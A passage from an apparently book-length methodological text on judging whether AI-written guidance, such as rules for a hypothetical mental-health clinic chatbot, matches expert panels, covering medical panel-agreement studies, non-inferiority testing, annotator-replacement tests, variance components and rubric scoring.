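Shekelle and colleagues' panels were as alike as random selection could make them. Panels convened by different organisations will usually differ more, partly because their members come from different specialties. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001), 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries used a nine-point scale to rate 842 possible reasons for bypass surgery or angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens a narrowed artery from inside. Depending on the patient's condition, the surgeons rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists did, and bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher.

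Each group favoured the treatment it performs. That could be self-interest, or each specialty may know its own successes best. Either way, the panel's verdicts depend partly on who is chosen to sit on it. For stable angina, where the gap over angioplasty was widest, replacing three of nine cardiologists with surgeons would lower the panel's average rating of angioplasty by 1.22 × 3/9, or 0.4 points, enough to move a borderline scenario into another category. Nationality seemed to matter less, although the Spanish members rated angioplasty above the average for three of the four conditions. But with only two or three people per country, this pilot study could easily have missed a national pattern.

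The effect can be much larger on particular questions. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) describes one panel of only ophthalmologists and two multispecialty panels. The ophthalmologists judged surgery inappropriate in 0.4% of 2,894 scenarios (about 12), while the multispecialty panels judged it inappropriate in 6.6% and 7.3% (roughly 190 and 210).

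When the researchers applied the ratings to 1,020 real operations, most of this difference disappeared. The ophthalmologists and one of the mixed panels each rated 92% of the operations appropriate, because few real patients resembled the disputed scenarios. The other mixed panel, which worked by post, rated only 70% appropriate and many more uncertain. Its members and its method both differed from the ophthalmologists', so either could explain the gap. If the clinic tested its drafts only on ordinary messages, it could likewise conclude that psychiatrists and crisis-line staff want the same rules, even though they disagree sharply about overdoses.

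Practising doctors may see things differently from the selected experts on an official panel. Chan, Brindis and colleagues (2011), in *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization*, asked 85 cardiologists at ten American institutions to rate 68 scenarios that an official panel had already judged. The cardiologists gave their ratings before the panel's criteria were published, so they couldn't copy them. Their median rating fell into the same category as the panel's in 84% of scenarios. It matched in 34 of the 36 scenarios the panel rated appropriate, 16 of the 22 it rated uncertain, and seven of the ten it rated inappropriate. Agreement was again weakest on inappropriate procedures, which a guideline most needs to identify, though ten scenarios are very few.

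Individual cardiologists varied far more than the group. Their weighted kappas against the official panel ranged from 0.05, barely better than chance, to 0.76. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. A language model with a kappa of 0.4 would look mediocre on its own, but it would be well within the range of practising specialists. So it matters whether a study compares a model with one doctor or with the pooled view of 85.

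Panels may also differ because their patients and hospitals do. Every two years, specialists at the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference vote on how to treat breast cancer. After the 2021 vote, Khaled, Nada and colleagues (2022), in *Primary therapy of early breast cancer*, put 130 questions, most of them adapted from that conference, to 74 Egyptian experts. The two panels disagreed on 28. Many of these concerned genetic and laboratory tests, especially routine use of tests that measure the activity of many genes in a tumour. Khaled and colleagues think the likely cause is a difference in resources. If so, neither panel made a mistake, because each answered for the health system it knew. Similarly, psychiatrists in a city with a mobile crisis team might reasonably want the clinic's bot to hand over sooner than psychiatrists in a region without one would.

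Finally, some votes are so close that the panel's answer is partly luck. *Insights on postneoadjuvant treatment among patients with triple-negative breast cancer* compares three panels' votes on combining two drugs, olaparib and pembrolizumab, for patients with an inherited *BRCA* mutation and cancer remaining after initial treatment. Support was 62% at St. Gallen in 2023, 53% on a second international panel and 51.4% on a Brazilian one. All three majorities were in favour, but if 53% of all specialists support a treatment, a randomly chosen panel of 65 still has about a 31% chance of voting against it. A study that used such a panel as its standard would mark a model wrong for agreeing with most specialists.

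Published guidelines show the combined effect of all this. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 recommendations about COVID-19 patients with those of a reference guideline. Thirty-six had the same direction, but only eight also had the same strength. The figure for direction is more reliable because hardly any of the guidelines stated how strong their recommendations were. The panels may have looked at different evidence, so this was not a replication. However, McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007) note in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* that guideline bodies often disagree even when they cite the same trials.

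### Models and the St. Gallen panel

Several recent medical studies have compared language models with a single expert panel, just as other studies compared them with a single newspaper ethicist. The most careful is *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026), which used 81 questions from the St. Gallen vote of March 2025. Between 61 and 69 experts had answered each question. In August and September 2025, the researchers put the questions to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models have since replaced all four. Depending on the model, they gave the panel's most popular answer in 54% to 64% of cases.

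Questions with more options are harder to match by luck, so the researchers compared these figures with random guessing.

| Options | Models' agreement with the panel | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Three | 66.1% | 33.3% |
| Four | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| Five or more | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| All questions | 58.6% | 29.8% |

The models' answers clearly reflected some knowledge of breast cancer. But there were only 15 two-option questions, and the advantage over guessing on them had a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points, so it could be due to chance.

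The models also matched the panel more often when its members agreed with each other. The researchers scored the panel's unity from 0, for a vote no more concentrated than chance, to 100, for a unanimous vote. Each additional point multiplied the odds of a match by 1.04, so a rise of 50 points multiplied them by about seven. The models matched nearly unanimous votes 75% to 100% of the time, but matched the panel less than half the time when its consensus was weak. Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that models amplify the prevailing evidence and struggle where it is contested.

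That may be true, but a human voter would produce the same pattern. If the panel splits 45%, 30% and 25% between three options, a member picked at random will agree with the favourite 45% of the time. If the panel splits 95% to 5%, they will agree 95% of the time. The average share of votes for the favourite answer is therefore the rate at which a typical panellist matches the panel, and the models' 58.6% could be above or below that rate.

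Comparing the models with the panel as a whole requires a second panel. If another 65 specialists would choose the same favourite as the first panel on 60% of these questions, the models did about as well as experts could, but if they would do so on 95%, the models did badly. Khaled and colleagues' Egyptian panel differed from St. Gallen on 22% of its questions, but those questions came from an earlier conference, and the study may have used a different standard for what counted as a difference.

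An independent second vote would not be hard to organise. According to *Radiotherapy statements of the 18th St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus Conference*, the audience sometimes votes in addition to the panel, and a group of German experts regularly comments on the results. The organisers could ask either group to vote before it sees the panel's answers.

Without a second vote, someone has to interpret each mismatch. Here, a single breast cancer specialist who had seen both the panel's and the models' answers reviewed the 40 questions on which at most two of the four models matched the panel. The specialist attributed 18 of the disagreements to gaps in the models' knowledge or reasoning and called 14 defensible alternatives. In the remaining eight, the specialist judged that the models had raised a point that was consistent with the evidence and that the panel may have underrated.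 By this count, the models' answers were reasonable in 22 of the 40 disagreements, but another specialist might have classified them differently.

### When agreeing is too easy

A high agreement figure can be just as hard to interpret. For *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models on 1 June 2025 to answer "agree" or "disagree" to the 31 statements of a consensus on combining weight-loss drugs with surgery. The models included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reported concordance with the experts was 93%, and the kappa between the models was 0.81.

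Most of the 31 statements would be hard to dispute. One is that patients should hear about the risks and benefits of their treatment options, and nine call for more research. The experts had supported 18 unanimously and another 12 by at least 92%. Kermansaravi and colleagues calculated each statement's combined grade by averaging the experts' support with the models'. The 93% apparently refers to the 29 statements whose grade stayed the same. A program that printed "agree" every time would have changed only one grade and scored 97%.

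The reported kappa of 0.81 is also puzzling, because the study's table implies a value of about 0.06. The models were unanimous on 29 statements, two models dissented on another, and about one dissented on the last. On average, two models disagreed on about 1.64% of statements, and shuffling the same answers at random would produce 1.74%. The models' answers were consistent, but kappa can't show much when almost none of the answers are rejections. To test whether models can recognise bad recommendations, the study would have needed to include some, such as statements the experts had rejected.

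*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) did include rejected items. A Delphi panel of 77 surgeons, of whom 58 completed all three rounds, had voted on what studies of this surgery should report. Of the 166 items with published votes, 82 had strong agreement, 16 moderate agreement, and 68 none. In January 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate each item from 1 to 5.

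The models ranked the items sensibly, with ratings that correlated with the surgeons' level of support at 0.57 for GPT-5.2, 0.62 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. But they endorsed far too many items, and between 81% and 96% of their ratings were 4 or 5. All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons had supported, such as device speed settings (38%) and the use of forceps and graspers (30%). Only one item clearly had the surgeons' support but not the models'. When the researchers sorted the ratings into the panel's three categories, the models put 51% to 52% of items in the right one, compared with 49% if every item had been given a 5.

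A second panel would show whether a correlation of 0.71 is high. With about 60 to 77 voters, chance shifts an item's support by only around six percentage points, so two panels from the same surgical community should rank the items very similarly. It is harder to predict how a panel from elsewhere would vote. About 61% of these surgeons worked in Europe, and none were reported from Latin America, Africa or the Middle East. İyigün and colleagues accept that an answer that differs from the panel's may reflect what surgeons do in other places.

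The evidence that the models endorsed too many items is convincing even without a second panel, because much of it comes from their own answers. Claude and Gemini gave the top mark to all 14 items about complications, so their ratings couldn't help anyone decide which complications to leave out. GPT-5.2's ratings depended heavily on the prompt. In a test on 40 items, its share of 4s and 5s fell from 95% to 65% when a shorter prompt required a single digit as the answer and told the models not to decline. It isn't clear which of these changes made the difference.

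An item can look worthwhile on its own even if reporting all 166 would be a burden. The clinic could have the same problem if it asked a model to approve candidate rules one at a time. "Ask about medication" and "Ask about sleep" are both sensible, but a bot that followed every sensible rule might ask someone in distress 40 questions. Asking the model for the ten most important rules would be better, because it would have to choose among them.

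### Models that agree with each other

The most optimistic of these studies also used the oldest models. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about the role of AI in pathology by 2030. In mid-2024, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 each question five times at each of three temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are.

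The human experts reached consensus on 141 questions, or 78%. The models did so on 83% to 100%, depending on the model and its temperature (the randomness setting). At temperature zero, Llama 3 reached consensus on every question, including the 39 that had divided the experts. But this consensus came from one model answering the same question five times. As with five personas on one model, that is closer to one expert than to five. Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement reflects the model's internal consistency and doesn't make its answers more valid.

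The better test is whether the models' answers matched the experts', and mostly they didn't. GPT-4o did best, but its median on the seven-point scale equalled the experts' on only 47% of questions. Llama 3 at zero temperature gave a higher median than the experts on 49%, and a higher median usually meant higher expectations of AI. A second panel would help even with this test, because two groups of 24 experts might easily differ by a point on a forecast.

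Fewer differences between the models and the experts were statistically significant at higher temperatures, which the researchers interpret as the models moving closer to the experts. A simpler explanation is that the models' five answers became more scattered, which makes differences harder to detect. GPT-4o's medians matched the experts' no more often at the highest temperature than at zero.

Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, but the models can share a mistake. In the St. Gallen study, the four models chose the same option on only 29 of the 81 questions, yet all four still made some of the same errors. In seven scenarios about drugs that slow the division of tumour cells, none of them mentioned NATALEE, a major trial of one such drug, although one model used its results correctly elsewhere. In another scenario, all four used the cancer's stage after initial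 treatment to decide whether a patient qualified for these drugs, but the relevant trials had used the stage before treatment.

### What the model and the experts had already seen

A match with a panel means little if the model learned the panel's answers. The obesity consensus came out in 2024, and Kermansaravi and colleagues think it was probably part of the models' training data. The pathology study was also freely available before the models were tested, and the models could draw on newer developments that the experts didn't have when they answered.

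İyigün and colleagues tried to detect this kind of contamination. With web search turned off, they asked the models who had written the consensus, how large the panel was, and how many surgeons had supported particular items. They also asked about two items they had made up. No model could identify the authors or the panel size. GPT-5.2 gave the correct figure, 92%, for one real item, but it also gave 92% for an invented one, so it was probably giving a default figure that happened to be right.

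The invented items are a clever control that other researchers could easily copy, but they mainly detect memorised details. A model could absorb a panel's conclusions from articles that repeat them, just as a psychiatrist may follow a professional guideline for years without being able to say which committee wrote it.

Collecting the model's answers before the experts publish theirs gives better protection. Oseledchyk and colleagues told the models to use only evidence from before March 2025 and checked all 324 answers for signs of the conference. They found none, but some answers cited later versions of a treatment guideline, so the instruction had not worked reliably. The check also depended on the models' own account of their searches. More reassuringly, the researchers say the panel's detailed votes came out only after the last model had answered. The clinic could get the same protection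 by saving the model's draft and its verdicts on the test messages before the psychiatrists publish anything.

Human replications need this precaution too. Khaled and colleagues built their survey from a published account of the St. Gallen vote, and some of their 74 experts may well have read it. If so, their agreement with the original panel overstates how much two independent panels would agree. Chan and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting ratings before publication.

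The model can also influence the panel. Kermansaravi and colleagues propose that, in future Delphi studies, models should judge each statement in parallel with the experts, who would then see the models' answers and reasons before the next round. But people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so such a panel would be no more independent of the models than Speed and Metwally's hybrid panel was of Gemini.

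Oseledchyk and colleagues suggest measuring the influence by showing an AI-written summary to only some of the panellists. The main outcome would be the change in how widely the votes are spread. This would show whether the summary affects the vote, but not whether the effect is good. The votes could converge because the panellists learned of a decisive trial from the summary, or because they all accepted the same error. On some questions, the organisers could tell these apart by deliberately leaving something out of the summary and counting how many panellists notice, provided the organisers correct the omission before anyone uses the result.

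### What a second panel would add

Suppose the clinic recruits two panels of psychiatrists from the same list, gives both the same messages and evidence, and keeps them apart. It can then make three comparisons. The invented figures below show how often each pair gives the same verdict.

| Model and panel A | Model and panel B | Panels A and B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 95% | The model misses something that both panels see |
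| 80% | 80% | 80% | The model differs from each panel about as much as they differ from each other |
| 95% | 70% | 72% | The model sides with panel A, or learned from its text |

A clinic with only panel A would see 80% in the first two cases and could not tell them apart. In the third, it would see 95% and consider that a good result. The model would look excellent or poor depending on which panel happened to come first.

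Raw percentages have the same problem here as in the coronary study, so the clinic should repeat the comparison using only the messages where at least one panel objected to a reply. It should also check whether the two panels disagree about facts, which its records may settle, or about values. If they disagree about values, the model's draft isn't wrong just because it matches only one panel's view.

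Two panels that agree may still share a mistake. American doctors were once reluctant to tell patients that they had cancer, and a second panel of doctors from that time would readily have agreed with the first.

### When one panel is enough

A panel can be replicated without recruiting more people, which avoids the usual objection that experts are busy and a second panel doubles the time they must give. If the clinic has 18 psychiatrists, it can divide them at random into two panels of nine before anybody discusses anything. Each panel gives a less precise answer than all 18 would, but the clinic learns how much the answer depends on who happens to be on the panel. It could save more time by having the second panel rate only a sample of the messages. To find out what psychiatrists as a group overlook, the clinic would still have to invite others, such as crisis-line staff or patients.

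Accountability is a better argument. The Institute of Medicine's committee named credibility and accountability as the themes behind its whole list of qualities. A named panel can publish its reasons, answer complaints and correct its mistakes. A second panel convened only for research has no such duties, and if the two disagree, somebody still has to decide which rules apply. Official standing can settle that. If the law requires the clinic to follow a national guideline, the test is whether the model's draft complies with it, whatever another panel would have written. The clinic could then fairly say that the draft conforms to the guideline, but not that it is as good as expert guidance in general.

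One panel is also enough when it can point to evidence that anyone can check. The specialist who reviewed the St. Gallen answers could establish alone that the models had left out a trial. Likewise, if one psychiatrist notices that the clinic's draft recommends a dangerous drug combination, the clinic should remove the recommendation at once.

If a panel of nine psychiatrists votes six to three against the model's rule on confidentiality, the clinic can't yet say that the profession rejects it. Even if two thirds of all psychiatrists opposed the rule, a second panel of nine would approve it about one time in seven.

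## Showing equivalence rather than failing to find a difference

Suppose staff at the clinic apply the psychiatrists' draft to 20 messages and the model's draft to 20 others. An independent panel then endorses 16 of the first 20 verdicts and 11 of the second 20. The model's draft does worse by 25 percentage points, but an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the clinic could truthfully report "no significant difference from experts". This would not show that the drafts are equally good, because a study with so few messages would detect only very large differences.

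### Reversing the burden of proof

In an ordinary test, the researcher starts by assuming that the two drafts are equally good and gives up that assumption only if the data contradict it. Someone who hopes to find no difference can therefore succeed by collecting too little data. In a non-inferiority test, the researcher starts by assuming that the machine's draft is worse by at least some margin Δ, and has to refute this. If d is the machine's endorsement rate minus the experts', the two hypotheses are

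H₀: d ≤ −Δ and H₁: d > −Δ.

The researcher calculates a confidence interval for d and claims non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies above −Δ.

The method is routine in drug trials, where giving sick people a placebo is often unethical, so researchers have to compare a new drug with an existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance is *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). The most recent European text is the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

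Suppose a panel endorses 80% of the verdicts reached with the psychiatrists' draft and 78% of those reached with the model's, and the clinic has set a margin of 5 points. Each draft gets its own set of messages.

| Messages per draft | p-value, ordinary test | Lower bound, one-sided 95% | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.62 | −8.7 | −10.0 to 6.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.12 | −4.1 | −4.5 to 0.5 |
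| 20,000 | below 0.001 | −2.7 | −2.8 to −1.2 |

The ordinary test finds no significant difference with either 200 or 2,000 messages, but only the larger study supports the claim that the model's draft is at most 5 points worse. With 20,000 messages, the draft is clearly worse but still passes, because "non-inferior" means only "not worse by more than Δ" and its 2-point deficit is smaller than that margin.

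The EMA normally expects the two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter, but both bounds lead to the same verdicts here. Reports should state which one the researchers used, along with the margin and how they chose it. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* includes these among its reporting requirements.

The clinic needs far fewer messages if it applies both drafts to the same ones. Suppose the panel endorses both verdicts on 74% of messages, only the psychiatrists' on 6%, only the model's on 4%, and neither on 16%. The rates are still 80% and 78%, but only the 10% of messages with a split result add noise to the comparison. With 500 messages, the two-sided interval runs from −4.8 to 0.8, and the model's draft passes.

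An equivalence test adds an upper limit, so the whole interval must lie between −Δ and +Δ. The clinic doesn't need an upper limit for endorsement rates, since it wouldn't object to a draft that beat the psychiatrists'. It might want one for how often the bot calls relatives, where too many calls are a problem as well as too few. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated models that were more accurate than the human raters. These models passed a non-inferiority test 98% of the time but passed an equivalence test with the same margin only 3% of the time, mostly because they were too accurate to count as equivalent.

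Careless work makes non-inferiority easier to show. Suppose the true endorsement rates are 80% and 70%, but half the time the judges toss a coin instead of reading. The clinic would then see rates of about 65% and 60%, a gap of five points instead of ten. In an ordinary trial, such carelessness hides a real benefit, so researchers have a strong reason to avoid it, but here it makes the machine more likely to pass. EMA calls a study's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity. In a drug trial, the most direct way to check it is to give a third group of patients a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial probably couldn't have detected an inferior new drug either.

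### How large a shortfall to allow

The margin of 5 points has so far been arbitrary, but the choice of margin can determine the result. In Meincke and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with a newspaper ethicist, the interval for the difference in ratings had a lower bound of −0.26. The model would have passed with a margin of 0.3 and failed with one of 0.25, so researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data.

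In medicine, the margin depends partly on how far the existing drug beats a placebo. In EMA's example, the 95% interval for that advantage runs from 10 to 16 points. A margin of 4 points then preserves at least 60% of the advantage if the true figure is 10 or more. EMA adds that preserving a fraction of the benefit doesn't justify a margin clinically. If the existing drug does a great deal of good, losing 40% of that benefit could be disastrous. EMA also rejects choosing a margin just because a study of feasible size could meet it.

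For every 1,000 messages the clinic answers, a 5-point shortfall means 50 more replies that the panel won't endorse. That may be tolerable if the replies are slightly cold but not if they concern overdoses, so the clinic should set separate margins for different kinds of message. Patients have at least as good a claim as psychiatrists to set those margins.

Rules written by lay people could serve as the placebo. If the psychiatrists' rules score only 4 points higher than the lay rules, a draft could meet a 5-point margin and still be worse than the lay rules.

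The clinic could also base the margin on the difference between two human panels. Suppose the same judges endorse 80% of verdicts under panel A's rules and 76% under panel B's. If the clinic would have accepted either panel, it already tolerates a shortfall of 4 points from human experts, and it seems unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard. This is the most natural margin for value judgments because it doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts.

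This approach has two serious problems, however. One pair of panels gives a noisy estimate, because with 500 separate messages per panel, chance could easily move the distance between them by five points in either direction. Panels that disagree widely would also justify a very wide margin, so the test would be easiest for the machine to pass where the experts are least reliable.

Both problems affect existing methods. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one human rater at a time with GPT-4o mini and tested whether Krippendorff's alpha stayed the same. They based the margin on two separate groups of raters:

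Δ = (α_a − α_b) × fraction,

where the fraction sets how strict the test is. For ratings of the truthfulness of political statements, the margin averaged 0.034, with a standard deviation of 0.030 between runs. The model failed, although alpha was 0.100 with it and 0.098 without it. Random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090, well within the average margin, because one rater among 43 makes little difference. The formula also compares how consistent each group is internally, so two groups that were each unanimous and disagreed about everything would get a margin of zero.

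Omar and colleagues scale the margin to the disagreement among the human raters. With their default setting and three raters per item, the test allows disagreement to increase by at most a tenth when the model replaces one rater. For Bentley and colleagues' clinicians, whose alpha was 0.77, that would allow alpha to drop by 0.023. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had an alpha below 0.2 on seven of their eight factors.

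The clinic could avoid the perverse result by using the distance between panels only to tighten the margin. It would first set the margin based on the consequences for patients and check that it is well below the experts' advantage over lay rules. If expert panels were reliably closer together than this margin, a draft would have to come equally close before the clinic called it as good as an expert panel's.

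### Leaving out one expert at a time

A model could also be compared with individual experts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one expert at a time and check whether the model or that expert agrees more with the others. They recommend at least three experts. To test a draft this way, the clinic would use the verdicts someone reached by applying it.

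For each message, let S be the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict. Then, for left-out expert j,

ρ_j(model) = share of messages on which S(model) ≥ S(expert j)

ρ_j(expert) = share of messages on which S(expert j) ≥ S(model).

Ties count for both. The model beats expert j if the data reject the hypothesis

ρ_j(model) ≤ ρ_j(expert) − ε,

after a correction for testing several experts. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

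Suppose the clinic leaves out psychiatrist C and uses 100 messages. The model is closer to the other two psychiatrists on 15 messages, C is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.80 for the model and 0.85 for C. The model beats C with ε set at 0.2 (p < 0.01), even though C was closer more often, but it doesn't with ε set at 0.05.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing experts saves more money and effort. Such a wide margin is one reason why 50 to 100 messages are often enough for their test. EMA, however, doesn't accept a new drug's other advantages as grounds for a wider margin. EMA's rule is better for the clinic because a low price doesn't make a slightly worse draft equivalent, even though it may be a good reason to choose that draft.

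Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. One dataset, in which experts had judged emotional support for queer teenagers, resembles the clinic's task. GPT-4o passed on that dataset overall, but when the researchers analysed its ten questions separately, every model passed on sensitivity and none passed on four other questions, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

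A model can also do well by giving the most common answer, because it then ties often. In a dataset of summaries, the experts' majority score for consistency was the maximum 89% of the time. The only model that did well on consistency was the only one that gave the maximum score about as often as the experts did. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare verdicts more weight, which the clinic would certainly need to do if most replies were acceptable.

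The same paper proves that a model gets a perfect score if it always gives the majority verdict. This creates a more serious weakness, because if the experts all share a bias, a model that copies it will score perfectly and a model that avoids it will lose. For example, a model that favoured telling patients they had cancer would have lost to each of three typical American doctors in 1960.

Panels whose members could share a bias are easy to find. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports a version of the test in which the model beat all three annotators, who were graduate students in natural language processing. That is reasonable evidence only that the model could replace another such student. Humans and AI may agree because the label is correct or because the judges share a bias, and *JABER* (2026) proposes tracking both explanations as further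 judgments come in.

Omar and colleagues, who include the original test's three authors, tried their newer version on pictures with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is strong evidence that the test works on questions of fact, but nobody can run the same check on values. On a collection of moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, replacing one of three human ratings with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. The model may have judged better than a typical rater or just stayed closer to the majority. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with the humans.

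Testing groups of raters separately can reveal some biases. In a dataset where 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. Only one of the four passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters. This is a reason for the clinic to recruit panels with different backgrounds.

### Where the spread comes from

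In the worked example with 2,000 messages per draft, the interval allowed for the luck of which messages the clinic happened to draw. It didn't allow for which psychiatrists had joined the panel or which staff had applied the drafts. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, divides the spread in scores into variance components, one for each source. A simplified version for the clinic is

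Var(d) = σ²_panel / P + σ²_expert / (P × E) + σ²_applier / A + σ²_case / N.

P is the number of panels, E the number of experts on each, A the number of people who apply each draft, and N the number of messages. Each σ² is the variance in the gap between the drafts across panels, experts, appliers or messages, and the last term also includes leftover noise. A fuller version would add interactions, such as some panels being stricter only about overdoses.

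Adding messages shrinks only the last term. Suppose the gap between the drafts varies from panel to panel with a standard deviation of 2 points. Leaving out the terms for experts and appliers, and keeping the 2-point shortfall from before, the lower bounds are:

| Panels | Messages per draft | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.5 | −10.9 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.4 | −6.7 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 2.0 | −6.0 |
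| 2 | 2,000 | 1.9 | −5.7 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 1.5 | −4.9 |

The model's draft passes with eight panels and 2,000 messages, but with one panel it fails however many messages the clinic collects, because the lower bound never rises above −5.9.

These bounds apply only if the clinic wants to generalise to psychiatrists it didn't recruit. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its raters as random samples so that it can generalise beyond them. If the clinic cares only about its own panel's opinion, it can drop the panel term, and the earlier result with 2,000 messages still holds for that panel.

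The table also assumes that the clinic knows how much panels vary, but two panels are too few to estimate this well. If the shortfall is 1 point with one panel and 3 with the other, the 95% interval for the average over all such panels runs from −14.7 to 10.7. A clinic with two panels should therefore claim only that the draft passed with those two.

A pilot study can show where extra effort would help most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends estimating the variance components in a small pilot and using them to project the error of the planned study. In its applications, one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance. The choice of judge model was most often one of them, while repeating the same query mattered much less. But the pilot has to resemble the real task. In *Using Large Language Models to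 Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the variance from differences in rater harshness was 0.249 on one task and 6.343 on another.

### A study of the clinic's rules

The clinic could combine these methods in one study. Some parts of the design below are established practice elsewhere, but the combination is a proposal.

Before anyone writes a rule, the clinic publishes its margins, its planned analysis and a list of severe errors. It then draws two panels of psychiatrists at random from the same pool and keeps them apart. Each panel writes a set of rules, as do the model and a group of a few adults without clinical training. All four have the same brief, evidence and length limit.

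An editor who doesn't know the sources puts the four texts into one format and style, and a second person checks that the editing hasn't changed the meaning of any rule. The editing takes a legitimate advantage away from whoever wrote most clearly, since clarity is part of good guidance. The clinic could measure that advantage separately by testing the unedited texts on a few messages.

The clinic draws its test messages only after all four texts are final, so that nobody can write rules to fit them. It might take 500 at random from the messages that have arrived since, plus 300 emergencies. Three staff members apply each text without seeing the others, because someone who has read two might fill a gap in one with a rule from the other. For each message, they pick an action from a fixed list, such as giving out the crisis number, asking about danger, or calling a clinician. The bot should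 apply each text too, since it may interpret the rules differently from the staff.

Each panel then judges the actions that came from the other panel's rules, the model's and the lay people's, without knowing which text led to which action. Judges may favour actions that match the rules they wrote, but the other panel's rules and the model's face the same bias. The judges never see the rules behind the actions, so polished prose can't sway them. When several texts lead to the same action, they judge it only once.

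The model's draft passes if, with each panel, the whole interval for the draft's score minus that of the other panel's rules lies above −Δ. The psychiatrists' rules must also clearly beat the lay rules. If they don't, matching the psychiatrists would be no great achievement, because either the judges can't recognise good guidance or psychiatric training adds little to these rules.

Severe errors need their own count, because a draft could match the experts' 80% and still have its failures concentrated in emergencies. Severe errors might include offering no help after an overdose or disclosing a user's message to a violent partner. Drug trials also test separately whether a new treatment raises the risk of serious harm. Even if the staff make no severe errors on the 300 emergencies, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases).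 A random sample of 500 messages might contain only a handful of emergencies, so the clinic has to add more.

| Part of the design | Standing |
|---|---|
| Margin and analysis fixed in advance | Established in drug trials |
| A control that the experts should beat | Established in drug trials; using lay-written rules is a proposal |
| Severe errors counted separately | Established in drug trials; the list for a chatbot is a proposal |
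| Blind judging and held-out cases | Established in trials and machine learning respectively |
| Variance components | Established in educational testing; applying them to panels that write rules is a proposal |
| Two independent panels | A few precedents, such as the RAND replications |
| Style-matched texts, separate appliers, panels that judge each other's rules | Proposals for this comparison |
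| A margin for value judgments | No accepted method |

If the draft passes with one panel and fails with the other, the clinic should look at the messages that led to the different results. If the panels turn out to hold different values, the clinic would have to decide which panel its rules should follow.

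## Generated criteria tested against expert-written criteria

Research on rubrics comes closest to the study just described. Experts have written thousands of rubrics for testing chatbots, so researchers can ask a model to write its own for the same questions and compare the two. The main studies compare how closely the rubrics resemble each other, the verdicts they lead to, or the quality of the replies that result from using them. None adds a second, independent set of human criteria.

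### How a rubric produces a score

For the medical benchmark HealthBench, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each question. One question comes from someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) prints the physicians' 14 criteria for this question alongside ten by Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The table paraphrases four from each set.

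| Physicians | Points | Qwen3-14B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises arranging immediate transport with the staff | 10 | Recommends immediate transfer if complications arise | 5 |
| Mentions warning signs such as heavy bleeding | 9 | Lists red flags that require transfer | 4 |
| Explains what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first | 7 | Acknowledges uncertainty where appropriate | 2 |
| Advises pulling hard on the baby's head if the shoulders are stuck | −10 | Avoids suggesting home treatment without professional care | −5 |

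A judge, usually a language model, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is then

score = points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points.

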